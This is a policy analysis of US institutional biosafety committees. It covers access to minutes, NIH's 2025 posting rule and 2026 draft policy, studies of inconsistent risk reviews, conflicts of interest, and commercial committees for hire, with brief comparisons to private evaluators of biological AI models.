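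In the autumn of 2021, Undark tried its own version of Hammond's test, asking eight New York-area institutions for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. An email to the Albert Einstein College of Medicine committee's listed public address bounced because the address accepted messages only from insiders and approved senders. SUNY Downstate did not reply. After six weeks and repeated reminders, none of the eight had supplied minutes.

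Columbia, New York Medical College, NYU Langone Health and Rockefeller eventually released their minutes and invited a reporter to a meeting. Rockefeller had refused Hammond's request in 2006, and Columbia had at first declined to let the reporter attend. A fifth institution, Weill Cornell Medicine, had its minutes ready to post after nearly five months. NYU Langone held its meeting entirely online but required the reporter to watch from a conference room in Manhattan with a communications officer, a biosafety administrator and someone from the legal office.

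Eight institutions in one metropolitan area cannot represent a national system, and Georgia State, Vanderbilt and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill answered faster. But the test does show that an institution that is evasive, or silent for six weeks, may still have an active committee. The reporter watched three of these committees and found brisk discussion. At NYU Langone, members considered whether a laboratory had adequate precautions for a coronavirus strain adapted to infect mice. At Columbia, a community member with experience of clinical research questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses had done enough to keep them apart.

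Undark also could not establish whether the biosafety committee at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China had ever met, or what it had done. The institute had received NIH money through a nonprofit in New York, and overseas recipients, too, had to form a committee if they did this kind of work. Grant proposals to NIH mentioned the institute's committee, but an NIH spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the agency had ever registered it.

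### Reasons for withholding minutes

An institution may want to keep its minutes private even if its committee works properly. Activist groups oppose some genetic engineering, and by 2022 virologists and other scientists were reporting threats and harassment. Knowing a laboratory's location could help a thief. Companies and university inventors have trade secrets to protect. Rebecca Moritz, then the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she fully supported transparency as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety. She added that some institutions "would prefer just no one to know what they're doing".

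The Sunshine Project had filed more than 1,000 requests for laboratory records, and in Hammond's experience institutions could address security concerns by removing a few details, such as room numbers and descriptions of security systems. Many records did not contain these details. He complained that public institutions blacked out far more than they needed to, while many private laboratories were not subject to any open records law.

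NIH's current rules are largely consistent with his view. An institution may redact trade secrets and specific information that would directly compromise institutional or national security, but NIH expects it to do so judiciously and consistently, and thinks most institutions can document their reviews without including such material. An institution may not redact information that is already widely available elsewhere, which generally includes the names of committee members and investigators, the agents they use and their grant numbers. According to NIH's guidance on writing minutes (NIH, 2025), this applies even to select agents. An institution should give its general location, so that people nearby can understand what research goes on around them, but need not give building addresses.

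NIH's reply to the harassment argument is less convincing. NIH is right that a determined person could find an investigator's name in a grant database or a journal, but minutes list the name, the pathogen and the town together, which saves that person some work. After Hammond's survey, the Medical College of Georgia had replaced names with numbers, which NIH's rule would now normally forbid. NIH does let institutions withhold committee members' home addresses and telephone numbers. The remaining risk falls on individual scientists, and NIH has in effect decided that public scrutiny justifies that risk.

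Openness may also reduce hostility. Boston University voluntarily posted all of its minutes after a long local dispute over its high-containment laboratory. In Cambridge, Sam Lipson, who chaired the city's biosafety committee, once met two people responsible for flyers that had wrongly warned of bioweapons research. He explained how the city regulated laboratories and invited them to join a committee. They declined, and he never heard from them again. These cases may not be typical, because Boston and Cambridge have unusually strong local rules, and people who can already ask a city official questions may have less reason to be angry.

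When participation is voluntary, demands for openness can lead institutions to withdraw from the system, an option that companies had but most universities did not. In November 2006 the Sunshine Project filed complaints against 40 private-sector committees that had refused its requests for minutes. Hammond reported that by September 2007, 8 of the companies had provided at least some minutes, while 17 had taken their committee off NIH's register and provided nothing. Five claimed that they had never received the requests, one had suspended its research, and NIH had not yet replied about the other nine.

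### Posting minutes and incident reports

NIH changed its rule in 2025 to require institutions to post minutes on a public website for any meeting held on or after June 1, 2025. Institutions must post the minutes as soon as the committee has approved them and staff have made any permitted redactions, and must keep them online for at least five years. For earlier meetings, people still have to request the minutes.

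Posting minutes online removes the obstacles that Hammond and Undark ran into. People no longer have to find a working email address or wait five months for a reply by mail, and institutions can't choose whose requests to answer. Repeating Hammond's survey would now mostly mean comparing NIH's public list of committees with the minutes on institutions' websites. A useful survey would also have to assess their content, because an institution could post minutes with as little detail as many of those Hammond collected.

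The rule on posting minutes works less well for the inactive committees that caused the original problem. A committee that never meets has no minutes to approve or post. NIH sets no minimum number of meetings and expects committees only to meet as often as their work requires. An empty page might belong to an inactive committee, a small institution with no projects to review, or an institution that is ignoring the rule. Still, anyone who looked would now notice an empty page at a university with dozens of NIH grants for genetic engineering.

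The draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would tighten the rules on minutes by requiring a committee to approve them no later than its next meeting. This would stop a busy committee from leaving minutes in draft indefinitely, but it would not affect one that has stopped meeting. Every institution would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last up to four years. The assurance would include links, "to the maximum extent possible", to the institution's posted minutes, procedures and membership list, so an official could quickly see if a committee had posted nothing.

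NIH has offered a template for minutes since June 2025, but institutions may use another format if it covers the same information. The draft would make a template compulsory. This should make it much easier to compare institutions, and harder to move the substance of the minutes into an annex, as the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center did when Hammond requested its minutes. The drawback is that, after a few years, committees may enter much the same risk assessment for every mouse study.

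The draft's bigger addition is a requirement that institutions publicly post all incident reports, on a standard template. These would include reports of lesser incidents that only the committee has to review, such as a bite from an animal housed at biosafety level 2. Minor spills of low-risk agents would generally need no report if staff cleaned them up properly and nothing escaped containment. For serious incidents, the institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours or as soon as it knew, send a full report within 30 days, and later post NIH's final response alongside its own report. NIH would publish an annual summary.

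Outsiders now learn about accidents mainly when a committee happens to record them in its minutes. Hammond found several that way, including a 2003 accident in which a University of New Mexico researcher was jabbed with a needle carrying anthrax. He pointed out that relying on minutes made the more open institutions look the most dangerous. Texas A&M University released such records only under heavy pressure. If every institution had to post its reports, the honest ones would not look so much worse than the rest.

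That depends on people reporting accidents. Pearson told Congress that the University of Texas should have reported 15 incidents to federal authorities since 2000 but, until shortly before the hearing, had reported only 3. Two other Texas institutions with level 3 laboratories told Hammond that they had no record of any possible exposure to a disease-causing agent in seven years. They may have had no exposures, but more likely nobody recorded them. Public posting could make this worse by giving laboratories another reason not to report accidents. NIH seems aware of the danger, since the draft also encourages institutions to report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH could not use those reports to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

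### Reading the minutes

Good minutes show when a committee met, who attended, whether enough members were there to vote, and how the votes divided. They also show whether a community member attended and whether anyone with a conflict of interest stayed out of the decision. NIH also expects minutes to give the main reasons for the committee's decisions. They do not have to attribute remarks to individuals, so a reader may learn that a member objected without learning whether it was the virologist or the biosafety officer.

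Minutes can also be false. AlphaVax, a North Carolina vaccine company with about $42 million in NIH grants, conceded that its committee had not met since May 2003. Yet in a memo of July 12, 2006, the company stated that the committee had "met and reviewed" an amendment that day, and it told the investigator to proceed. The company had emailed the documents to the members, but no meeting had taken place. Minutes must now list everyone who attended, which makes a false record riskier to invent because anyone named could contradict it.

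An outsider can occasionally catch a bad decision from the minutes alone. Hammond's review of minutes found that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had worked with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at biosafety level 3 in 2005 and 2006. By his reading, the Guidelines required level 4 because nobody had irreversibly disabled the copies from producing live virus. The committee had reviewed and approved the work, and NIH, which funded it, had not noticed the error. Hammond could see it because he had a written rule to compare the decision with.

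Most of a committee's decisions have no such rule behind them. A reader of the minutes from New York Medical College could have followed the debate over level 1 or level 2 and still not known who was right, because deciding that takes knowledge of the virus, the inserted gene and the laboratory. Public incident reports might eventually provide a partial check by letting researchers see whether projects approved at lower containment had more accidents. This would take years of records from many institutions, because serious accidents are rare at any one of them.

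## Different committees, different standards

Two committees can both be right to require different containment for the same experiment with a virus. One university may have a new laboratory and staff who have handled the virus for years, while another may plan to give the work to new students in a shared room.

Inconsistency should worry a government when two committees would reach different decisions about the same experiment in the same laboratory. The outcome then depends on who sits on the committee, and people near one university bear a risk that another university's reviewers would have refused. Some questions also don't depend on local conditions. Whether an experiment is exempt from the NIH Guidelines, for example, should have the same answer everywhere.

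Complaints about uneven standards rarely separate weak committees from competent committees that disagree. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of US biosafety policy, described the committees to Undark as "a very uneven system", although he thought that the Rutgers committee, on which he had served for 20 years, worked well. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told the magazine that in her experience weak programmes were rare. Neither was discussing whether two competent committees would agree on a particular experiment.

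### Surveys of how committees work

For *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees and received 261 replies. GAO considered adopting an emergency plan compulsory under the NIH Guidelines, but only 41% of public-sector committees had adopted one, compared with 73% of private-sector committees. Differences in buildings or staff would not excuse an institution from planning for a spill. However, other bodies sometimes handled compulsory duties instead of the committee, so some institutions whose committees had not adopted a plan may still have had one.

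Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many that responded were failing to train their members, and many were conducting expedited reviews without the full committee's input. Both practices violated NIH's requirements. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee.

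Undark gives no response rates or percentages, so we can't calculate a failure rate for the whole system from these findings. They are still fairly credible, because the institutions were reporting their own failings. The last finding is the most serious, because even a good committee can't review an experiment it doesn't know about.

These surveys are evidence that many institutions fell below a common minimum, and nobody can defend those shortfalls as local adaptation. The surveys don't directly show that committees made inconsistent decisions, since an untrained committee might reach the same decision as a trained one.

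*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a more recent survey by David Gillum, Kathleen Vogel and two colleagues, covers how US institutions oversee dual-use research. Institutions with larger biosafety teams reported more research that fell under the federal dual-use policy. Institutions that do more of this research may sensibly hire more staff to oversee it. Or larger teams may recognise cases that smaller teams miss, in which case similar experiments are getting different treatment. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

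### Giving reviewers the same projects

A better test holds the project constant and changes the reviewer. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) did this in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. They used four real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Everyone who assessed a project read the same background packet of four to eight pages, worked through questions adapted from a federal guide, and rated the risk of misuse from 1 to 5. They then said which of eight precautions they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project.

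The experts disagreed widely. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied about as much as the students' did, even though the experts had far more experience. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the precautions, only slightly more than expected by chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or about 30%. Two people who each endorsed 30% at random would agree on roughly 58% of them, mostly because both would leave out the same ones. Experts agreed more often, 81% of the time, about whether to modify or stop a project, but few of them wanted to do either.

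Greene and colleagues then estimated the chance that a committee would include no one who wanted to stop a given project. Two of the eight experts who answered for one project, which would use insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria, wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts share that view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of five includes none of them is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or about 24%. For a project to make psilocybin in bacteria, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or about 51%. Five is the minimum size for an institutional review entity, the local committee that assesses dual-use research under federal policy. Whether anyone on the panel argues for stopping a project could therefore depend on who happens to be chosen.

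The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because they rest on the opinions of two people in one case and one person in the other. Real panels also aren't random samples, and colleagues at one institution may think alike. That would leave more panels without a dissenter and make institutions differ more from one another.

Real committees could be more consistent than these individuals for several reasons. Committee members can discuss a project and ask the investigator for missing information, which the experts in the study could not do. The projects in the study were also borderline cases. Finally, the experts were assessing the risk of misuse, whereas biosafety committees mainly assess the risk of accidents, guided by risk groups, a federal manual and decades of laboratory experience.

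Even so, this is the best evidence of inconsistency in the strict sense, because every reviewer had the same information about the same laboratory. It is also more relevant to biological AI models than to a committee's ordinary work, because misuse is the main worry with models too and reviewers would have a smaller shared record to draw on.

### Scope creep

Committees also differ in what they review. Through "scope creep", some take on hazards that NIH does not require them to review, usually because nobody else at the institution has the right expertise.

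*Overcoming regulatory gaps in biological materials oversight by enhancing IBC protocol review* (Rainer and Cook, 2016) describes an example from North Carolina State University. The university's animal care committee inspected a reptile facility and asked for a list of species. Once the scientific names were translated, the committee learned that researchers were milking cottonmouths, coral snakes and several kinds of cobra for their venom. The biosafety committee was given the task of assessing the danger, and it brought in a herpetologist from the state zoo and a reptile curator from the state science museum.

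The committee examined how staff handled the snakes, how the facility contained them, and whether local emergency rooms could treat a bite. It then recommended returning some of the borrowed snakes to their owners, because antivenom was lacking and a bite could well have killed someone. The university agreed immediately. None of this involved recombinant DNA, but it was a good use of a local committee, which could respond to a hazard that federal officials were unlikely to have thought of.

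It seems to have become normal for committees to review more than NIH requires. In 1987, GAO found that 60% of committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work. Another 23% spent at least half their time on it but also oversaw things like infectious diseases, hazardous chemicals or radioactive materials, and the remaining 17% spent less than half their time on it. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a later national survey, reports that most respondents' committees reviewed biological hazards beyond NIH's requirements. The two surveys' questions differed, so their results don't measure the change exactly.

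Committees can reasonably set different standards when their universities face different hazards. A university without snakes, for example, doesn't need a policy on them. But if two universities work with the same unmodified pathogen and only one committee reviews it, the standards are inconsistent, because local conditions don't explain the difference. The current Guidelines allow this, though the draft policy would remove much of the inconsistency by covering the riskier unmodified agents.

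At a February 2026 meeting, microbiologists with biosafety expertise disagreed about whether biosafety committees should review plant research that isn't biomedical, according to a summary by NIH (2026). Some thought it was outside the committees' scope, while others said that nobody else would review work that needed no permit from the Department of Agriculture.

Extra duties also take time, and biosafety committees have little staff support. In the *Evolving Landscape* survey, 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86% for the animal care committee and 85% for the human subjects review board. Rainer and Cook support broader reviews but concede that the work can be onerous and that academic departments may not reward members for it. A committee that reviews snakes, nanoparticles and wild animal samples may have less time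 for the engineered viruses that NIH does require it to review.

Rainer and Cook also describe a problem that local knowledge can't solve. When researchers combine genes from a select agent with genes from an unregulated virus, their institution must determine whether the hybrid is itself a select agent. Institutions often ask the biosafety committee for help, and different institutions may reach different conclusions. One could then do the work in an ordinary laboratory while another applied the full federal security rules. Rainer and Cook present this as a risk and don't document a case, but such a difference would simply be inconsistent, because a virus's legal status doesn't depend on where it is studied.

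### The Boston University coronavirus

In October 2022, Boston University scientists posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus they had made from two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The university said its own biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work. NIH then asked whether the university should have consulted the agency first.

Weak local review probably doesn't explain what happened. That March, Undark had reported that all research in Boston at biosafety levels 3 and 4 needs approval from an independent committee that the commission convenes, and that the City Council has 30 days to examine the highest-risk proposals. Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at the university, told the magazine that the local rules didn't necessarily make anyone safer. Leon Bethune of the commission disagreed, writing that its laboratory inspections gave "assurance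 that federal oversight alone cannot provide".

That autumn, the university said it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH grants had only helped develop tools the researchers used. An official at NIH's infectious disease institute said the university's grant applications had not described the experiment. The university also denied that the work had made the virus more dangerous, because the hybrid was less deadly in mice than the original strain. Critics compared the hybrid with the milder, more recent strain that had supplied its other part, and by that comparison it looked more dangerous.

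Each side had a reasonable point. A university can hardly be blamed for not reporting an experiment if the rules didn't clearly require it. But if there is real doubt about whether an experiment makes a virus more dangerous, asking NIH takes very little effort, and a university that decides for itself has a stake in the answer. *Nature* published the study in January 2023, but publication did not settle whether the university should have told NIH about the experiment beforehand.

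The case is poor evidence that different committees apply different standards, because the two local bodies agreed with each other. Local reviewers disagreed with people outside Boston about which federal rules applied and what the hybrid should be compared with.

Gillum and Vogel (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*. They argue that most institutions interpret unclear rules in good faith and that others later judge their decisions against "stricter or shifting standards". Institutions then learn to make decisions they can defend to an outside reviewer, which may not be the ones that best fit the risk. They draw partly on discussions with biosafety professionals, who would gain authority from the changes Gillum and Vogel recommend. Still, the complaint is plausible, and it suggests that later federal criticism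 could make committees more cautious but not more consistent.

### Proposals for a common standard

In its March 2026 response to NIH, ABSA International asked the agency to separate clearly what it requires from what it leaves to local judgement. It also wanted biosafety committees to have authority, standards and funding comparable to those of the committees that oversee research on human subjects and animals. Members were blunter in comments attached to the response. One complained of "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution, and wanted NIH to consider an institution's safety record when awarding grants.

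More resources would help most where committees fall below the minimum. Biosafety staff from small research programmes told NIH in February 2026 that they often struggled to staff their committees and that shared forms and templates would reduce the burden, according to another NIH summary (2026). More resources would do less to resolve disagreement between experts, since the reviewers Greene and colleagues studied were already experienced.

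The association's members were divided over how much to standardise. One proposed a national online tool where researchers would enter an agent's properties and receive a mandatory minimum biosafety level. This would prevent what the member called "negotiation" between scientists and managers over safety. Another member objected to regulatory "scope creep" by NIH and argued that institutions should set the level through their own risk assessments. The objection got five likes and the proposal got one. This is a tiny sample, but it fits the association's general preference for local discretion.

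A mandatory minimum would let a committee require more containment when the building is poor or the staff are inexperienced, but would prevent an unusually relaxed committee from requiring less than the minimum. The current Guidelines already work partly this way, since they limit reductions in containment. The tool would work least well for new agents whose properties nobody has measured, and reviewers are most likely to disagree about those agents.

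In *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed a shared digital questionnaire for biosafety committees, modeled on the Netherlands Biosecurity Office's Dual-Use Quickscan. The paper responded to a White House request for comments on research with dangerous pathogens. The institute also suggested that NIH check a subset of reviews for completeness and publish examples of good ones. Where possible, it wanted numerical thresholds for deciding when researchers could "reasonably anticipate" a more dangerous pathogen.

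A questionnaire would ensure that every committee considered the same questions, but the evidence suggests that committees might still reach different answers. In the study by Greene and colleagues, all the experts worked through the same questions with the government's definition in front of them, and still disagreed. The students rated each project before and after answering the questions, and their average ratings barely changed. The questions may have brought individual students' ratings closer together, which a comparison of averages wouldn't show, but the result gives no reason to expect much convergence.

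Greene and colleagues suspect that experts and students differed over the psilocybin project partly because they disagreed about whether illegal drugs counted as a dual-use problem. A sentence in the instructions could resolve that. They also suggest giving reviewers background facts, such as how often projects of a given type succeed, and having members write down their views privately before any discussion. These measures would not settle how much risk is acceptable, which depends on values as well as facts.

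Checking reviews for completeness has a similar limit, because two complete reviews can reach opposite conclusions. NIH could learn more by sending the same protocol, with the same description of the laboratory, to several dozen committees and comparing their decisions. It could then change only the laboratory description and see whether the decisions changed. This would measure inconsistency separately from legitimate local variation, and it would cost little compared with inspecting every institution. A government could test private evaluators of biological AI models in the same way before relying on them.

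A common standard might have changed the result in Boston, depending on what it covered. A questionnaire would probably have made the university address the possibility of a more dangerous virus, but reviewers could still have answered no by comparing the hybrid with the original strain. A numerical threshold would have had the same problem unless it specified the comparison strain. Some of ABSA International's members wanted biosafety information in grant applications, but that would not have revealed an experiment the university paid for itself.

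The association's proposal for a single risk assessment framework "regardless of funding source" comes closer. If it had included a duty to tell NIH about any experiment of this kind, whoever paid for it, NIH would have known in advance. The local approvals might well have been the same, since both bodies had reviewed the work and accepted it, but NIH could have disagreed before the scientists made the virus.

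## Conflicts of interest: reviewing one's own institution, and committees for hire

Boston University had a stake in the answer when it decided that its hybrid coronavirus didn't need NIH's attention. Any university with its own committee has a similar conflict, because it wants the money and papers a project brings and also runs the committee that could hold the project up. People often confuse this conflict with two others: committee members may have to judge colleagues who have power over their careers, and NIH enforces safety rules on research it funds.

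### The institution's stake in its own research

Richard Ebright told Undark that the system makes the institution performing the research fully responsible for evaluating it, which creates an "inherent, built-in conflict of interest". He thought lax oversight was the expected, even intended, result of a voluntary programme that nobody monitored or enforced. He thinks his own committee at Rutgers works well, but his objection is that nothing in the structure makes a reluctant university examine its own work closely.

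Barbara Johnson, the biosafety consultant, thinks institutions have good reason to avoid a weak committee, because "there's just too many places where that can lead to trouble". An accident can injure staff and cost a university its grants. But these risks restrain a university only if it expects trouble, and serious accidents are rare. Utah State and Georgia evidently weren't worried enough to hold meetings. Johnson's experience may also be skewed, since an institution that hires a biosafety consultant probably cares more about biosafety than most.

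Those two universities are better evidence of neglect than of bias, though, because we can't tell how a committee that never meets would handle a lucrative project it ought to refuse. Virginia Tech's committee comes closer to showing bias, because it received proposals and approved them with little review. But nobody has shown that money was the reason, and inexperienced members might have done the same.

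NIH's main rule on conflicts requires members to recuse themselves from decisions on projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in. NIH's *IBC Self Assessment Tool* (2009) recommended, but did not require, that institutions also write a formal conflict policy. North Dakota State University's strict policy, *Conflict of Interest IBC Members* (2011), covers alternates, consultants and guests as well as members, and bars anyone with a conflict from both the discussion and the vote. NIH's draft biosafety policy would widen the national rule to cover a direct financial "or any other" conflict, but does not define the other kinds.

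Recusal can address a member's personal stake in a project, but not the institution's stake, which every employee on the committee shares. If all the employees had to withdraw whenever the institution stood to gain, often only the unaffiliated members would be left.

The draft also lets a recused member count towards the quorum. If a committee of five sets its quorum at three and only three members attend, one could recuse herself and leave two people to decide, both possibly colleagues of the investigator.

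Committees now leave a record that outsiders could use to check on recusal. *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026), from one committee's January meeting, has an entry for conflicts of interest under a project and a count of members for, against, abstaining and recused. A few hundred such records would show how often members recuse themselves, but not how often they fail to declare a conflict.

### Unaffiliated members in practice

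The task of checking the institution's own interest therefore falls mostly to the two unaffiliated members. On a committee of the minimum size, the three employees can outvote them by voting together, and on a larger committee two members hold a smaller share of the votes. They can still ask awkward questions and have the committee's answers recorded in the minutes.

At NIH's December 2001 conference on the committees, Terry Kwan, a community member of the committees at Harvard and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, argued for giving these seats to lay people. She thought lay members challenged scientists' shared assumptions and made them speak comprehensibly. Other participants said a local resident was more likely to ask, for example, whether anyone had told the fire department how to handle an emergency at the site. They agreed that institutions shouldn't fill the seats only with scientists,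 and that two seats should be the minimum.

Twenty years later, Undark found that community members were often scientists or biosafety experts. Zach Adelman, the former Virginia Tech chair, said of public participation, "I don't think that mission that NIH had in mind is fulfilled anywhere." The rules allow experts to serve in this role. The draft policy keeps the number of community members at two and doesn't require lay members either.

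An outside scientist may be as good a choice as a lay member, who might have missed the problem that Columbia's community member saw in the SARS and MERS plan. An outside scientist has no stake in the university's grants, but may share its researchers' view of which risks are worth taking. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has tried to make lay members more capable by offering free training to residents who are about to join a committee.

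Since June 2025, NIH has published the roster of every active committee with all members' names, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Someone could now look up the unaffiliated members and count how many are scientists to quantify Undark's impression.

### Judging senior colleagues

While he chaired Virginia Tech's committee, Adelman was seeking tenure, which requires the approval of senior colleagues. He sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough, and the conversations could become confrontational. He found the job gruelling but came away convinced that committees can work if the chair is committed and the university gives strong support.

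Participants at the 2001 conference had already identified this problem. Reviewers need to know the investigator's skills and experience, and the people who know them best are colleagues, some of them untenured. NIH's summary concludes that a well-constituted committee can balance familiarity with independence but doesn't explain how. Some participants took the more drastic position that employees of the institution should never vote.

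Recusal does little to address this conflict, because an untenured biologist who reviews a department head's project neither works on it nor has a direct financial interest in it. The draft's reference to "any other" conflict could cover the case, but a strict reading might remove everyone in a small department who understands the experiment. Secret ballots, or written opinions that members submit before the discussion, would protect a junior reviewer without losing the expertise, but they wouldn't help a chair like Adelman, who had to deliver the bad news in person.

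Adelman's account shows that a junior chair can stand up to senior colleagues, but not how many fail to, and those who gave in are unlikely to tell a reporter. Committees don't have to record in their minutes who raised an objection, so the minutes won't show this either.

### NIH as funder and enforcer

Critics in Cambridge objected in 1976 that NIH would be policing research it had chosen to fund. The objection has lasted. David Gillum of Arizona State University told Undark that many people who run biosafety programmes would agree that NIH perhaps "shouldn't be self-policing".

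Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of NIH's Office of Science Policy, replied that NIH's mission was to fund research responsibly and that oversight was the "responsible" part. NIH also argues that it is well suited to the job because it already reviews biomedical research in detail. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) still describes the agency as "well positioned" to lead a new era of oversight, in partnership with the committees and the public.

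Expertise is a fair reason to involve NIH, but it doesn't answer an objection about motives. Tucker also told Undark that NIH did not audit committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder", even though NIH's role as a funder was her reason for it to oversee safety.

The conflict is greater in NIH's own laboratories, where the agency both funds and conducts the research. These laboratories have their own biosafety committee, and the roster on NIH's website lists a local member with no affiliation to the agency. The draft policy would also apply to these laboratories, but NIH would be enforcing it against itself.

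No recusal rule exists for an agency, and NIH can't appoint two unaffiliated members to its enforcement office. But the draft would require institutions to post NIH's final response to each serious incident, so readers could see whether NIH had treated a favoured university leniently.

Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stronger controls on pathogen research, met NIH in January 2026. According to NIH (2026), the group's representatives wanted the new policy written into law and suggested that NIH could play a greater part in approving individual projects. NIH has a conflict of interest too, but for a single approval the university's is probably stronger. NIH had a budget of $46 billion in 2022 and loses little when one project stops, while a university may have hired staff and built a laboratory for it. NIH's conflict is more serious when a finding would reflect badly on a whole programme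 that it has backed for years.

There is little evidence on whether NIH is lenient with the institutions it funds. It made Virginia Tech review its research again, so it will sometimes act against a grantee. It is not known whether an agency that didn't fund these institutions would have acted sooner or more often.

### How a committee for hire works

An institution can hire a committee from a company instead of running its own. These commercial committees are the closest existing parallel to private evaluators that developers would pay to review biological AI models.

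The business grew out of gene therapy trials. By 2001, some trials were moving from medical schools to clinics that had no committee, and NIH's rules didn't specify whether a committee could be based somewhere else. Western Institutional Review Board, which already sold ethics reviews of research on people, had recently begun to sell biosafety reviews too. Its executive Cynthia Dunn told the conference how the biosafety reviews worked. Each site had its own committee with at least two local members unique to that site, but many of the committees shared the same core of experts. Someone from the site attended without a vote.

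Companies still use much the same model. NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* (2015) sets the conditions. The site must register the committee with NIH and accept the committee's authority in writing. If the company is far away, the two unaffiliated members should be local to the site. The committee must also show that it knows the site's laboratory conditions and training, and that someone at the site has the authority to carry out its instructions. Sabai Global's *IBC Site Contact Responsibilities* (2026) describes that person as a non-voting contact.

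These conditions are meant to keep the site responsible for its committee, but the companies do much of the paperwork. Advarra's *Gene Therapy Ready Site Network* advertises free NIH registration for sites that use the company's committee.

Undark reported in 2022 that three companies together ran more than 1,000 committees. Advarra had a core group of experts who each served on hundreds of committees, and community members in every major US city who could join one at short notice. It aimed to review proposals within six business days. Chris Jenkins started Clinical Biosafety Services in 2017 with one client, and by late 2021 it had 37 full-time employees and more than 500 committees. He said companies paid about $6,000 a year for the service and that the committee members his firm recruited earned about $150 per meeting.

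The industry has grown since. Advarra (2024) announced in October that its network had passed 1,500 sites, more than three times the number of committees of all kinds registered with NIH in 2001. Clinical Biosafety Services is now a subsidiary of Sabai Global, according to Sabai Global's *Leadership Team*. More recent prices don't seem to be public.

Most of the committees listed in NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committees with current registrations* are probably now for hire. About 175 of the first 190 names carry a company's label. That part of the alphabet is full of clinic chains such as Accellacare and Advanced Urology Institute, and the share would surely fall among the names beginning with "University". Counting names also exaggerates the companies' share of the work, because a clinic may be running one trial while a university committee handles hundreds of projects.

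### Does a paid reviewer approve too readily?

The suspicion is that a company with a reputation for saying no would lose business. But Daniel Eisenman, who ran Advarra's biosafety services, told Undark that "compensation is not affected based on the committee decision" and that any pressure to rubber-stamp proposals would ultimately hurt Advarra's reputation and make its reviews less valuable.

The reply about pay addresses the crudest form of bribery. A local member who earns $150 for an occasional meeting has little to lose by voting no. The company has more to lose, because a client who dislikes a decision can decline to renew. Core experts who serve on hundreds of committees for one company may also depend on it for much of their income, although Undark doesn't report what they earn.

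The reply about reputation depends on what the clients want. A drug company that pays for a trial, called the sponsor, has reason to want a careful review, since an infected nurse could stop the trial. But it can see how long a review took more easily than it can judge how careful the review was. The companies that sell reviews emphasize speed in their marketing. Advarra says its sites start trials twice as fast as sites with a local committee. LeadIQ's *Clinical Biosafety Services, a subsidiary of Sabai Global Employee Directory* reproduces Clinical Biosafety Services' description of a "two client relationship" with the institution and the sponsor, in which the firm's focus is "to accelerate the trial". A business directory is a weak source, but the wording matches how the industry presents itself elsewhere.

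Speed alone doesn't show that the reviews are careless. Much of the delay at a university is waiting for the next monthly meeting, while a company can call one whenever it needs to. In Advarra's 2024 announcement, an executive at Parexel, which runs trials for drug companies, praised Advarra for holding 68 committee meetings in one week to approve the first batch of sites for a single trial. That is nearly 14 meetings per working day. The product was presumably the same each time, so the experts needed to understand it only once. They still had to decide whether each site was fit to handle it, and the announcement doesn't mention any site that failed.

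No company appears to publish its rejection rate, and such rates would be hard to interpret. A company that approved 99% of its applications might be lax, or it might have resolved problems before the vote. Parexel's executive said that her side had checked the sites' applications for potential problems in advance, so a weak site could have fixed its plans or dropped out without a formal rejection. Trials at ordinary clinics are also often in their later stages, when researchers know the product well and there is less to object to. There is no published rate for university committees to compare with.

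The conditions that committees attach to approvals would be more informative. Large trials offer a good test, because a hired committee may review a product at one site while a university's own committee reviews the same product at another. If the university committees regularly asked for extra training or protective equipment and the hired ones didn't, that would be decent evidence that the hired committees were more lenient, especially if the clinics they reviewed were less experienced. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, though it has been possible since committees began posting minutes in 2025.

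It would be tedious work. WCG, another of the large companies, had kept minutes in its own online repository, but WCG's *Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (2026) told clients that this didn't satisfy NIH and that each had to post its own. NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) repeats the requirement. The rule keeps each site answerable for its committee but scatters one company's decisions across hundreds of clinics' websites.

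The most damaging evidence would be clients who switched companies after a refusal. Switching looks easy, since NIH's register lists Alliance for Multispecialty Research in Norfolk, Virginia, under three rival companies, and Albany Medical College has its own committee as well as one from WCG. An innocent explanation is that different sponsors prefer different companies. At the 2001 conference, an executive of the biotechnology firm Vical said the company often found a commercial provider for trial sites that had no committee.

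But a site with three registrations could also take its next trial to whichever company asked the fewest questions, and a developer with a choice of AI evaluators could do the same. The register lists only current registrations, without dates or reasons, so it can't be used to tell whether this happens. NIH could find out by asking each site to disclose any earlier refusal of the same trial.

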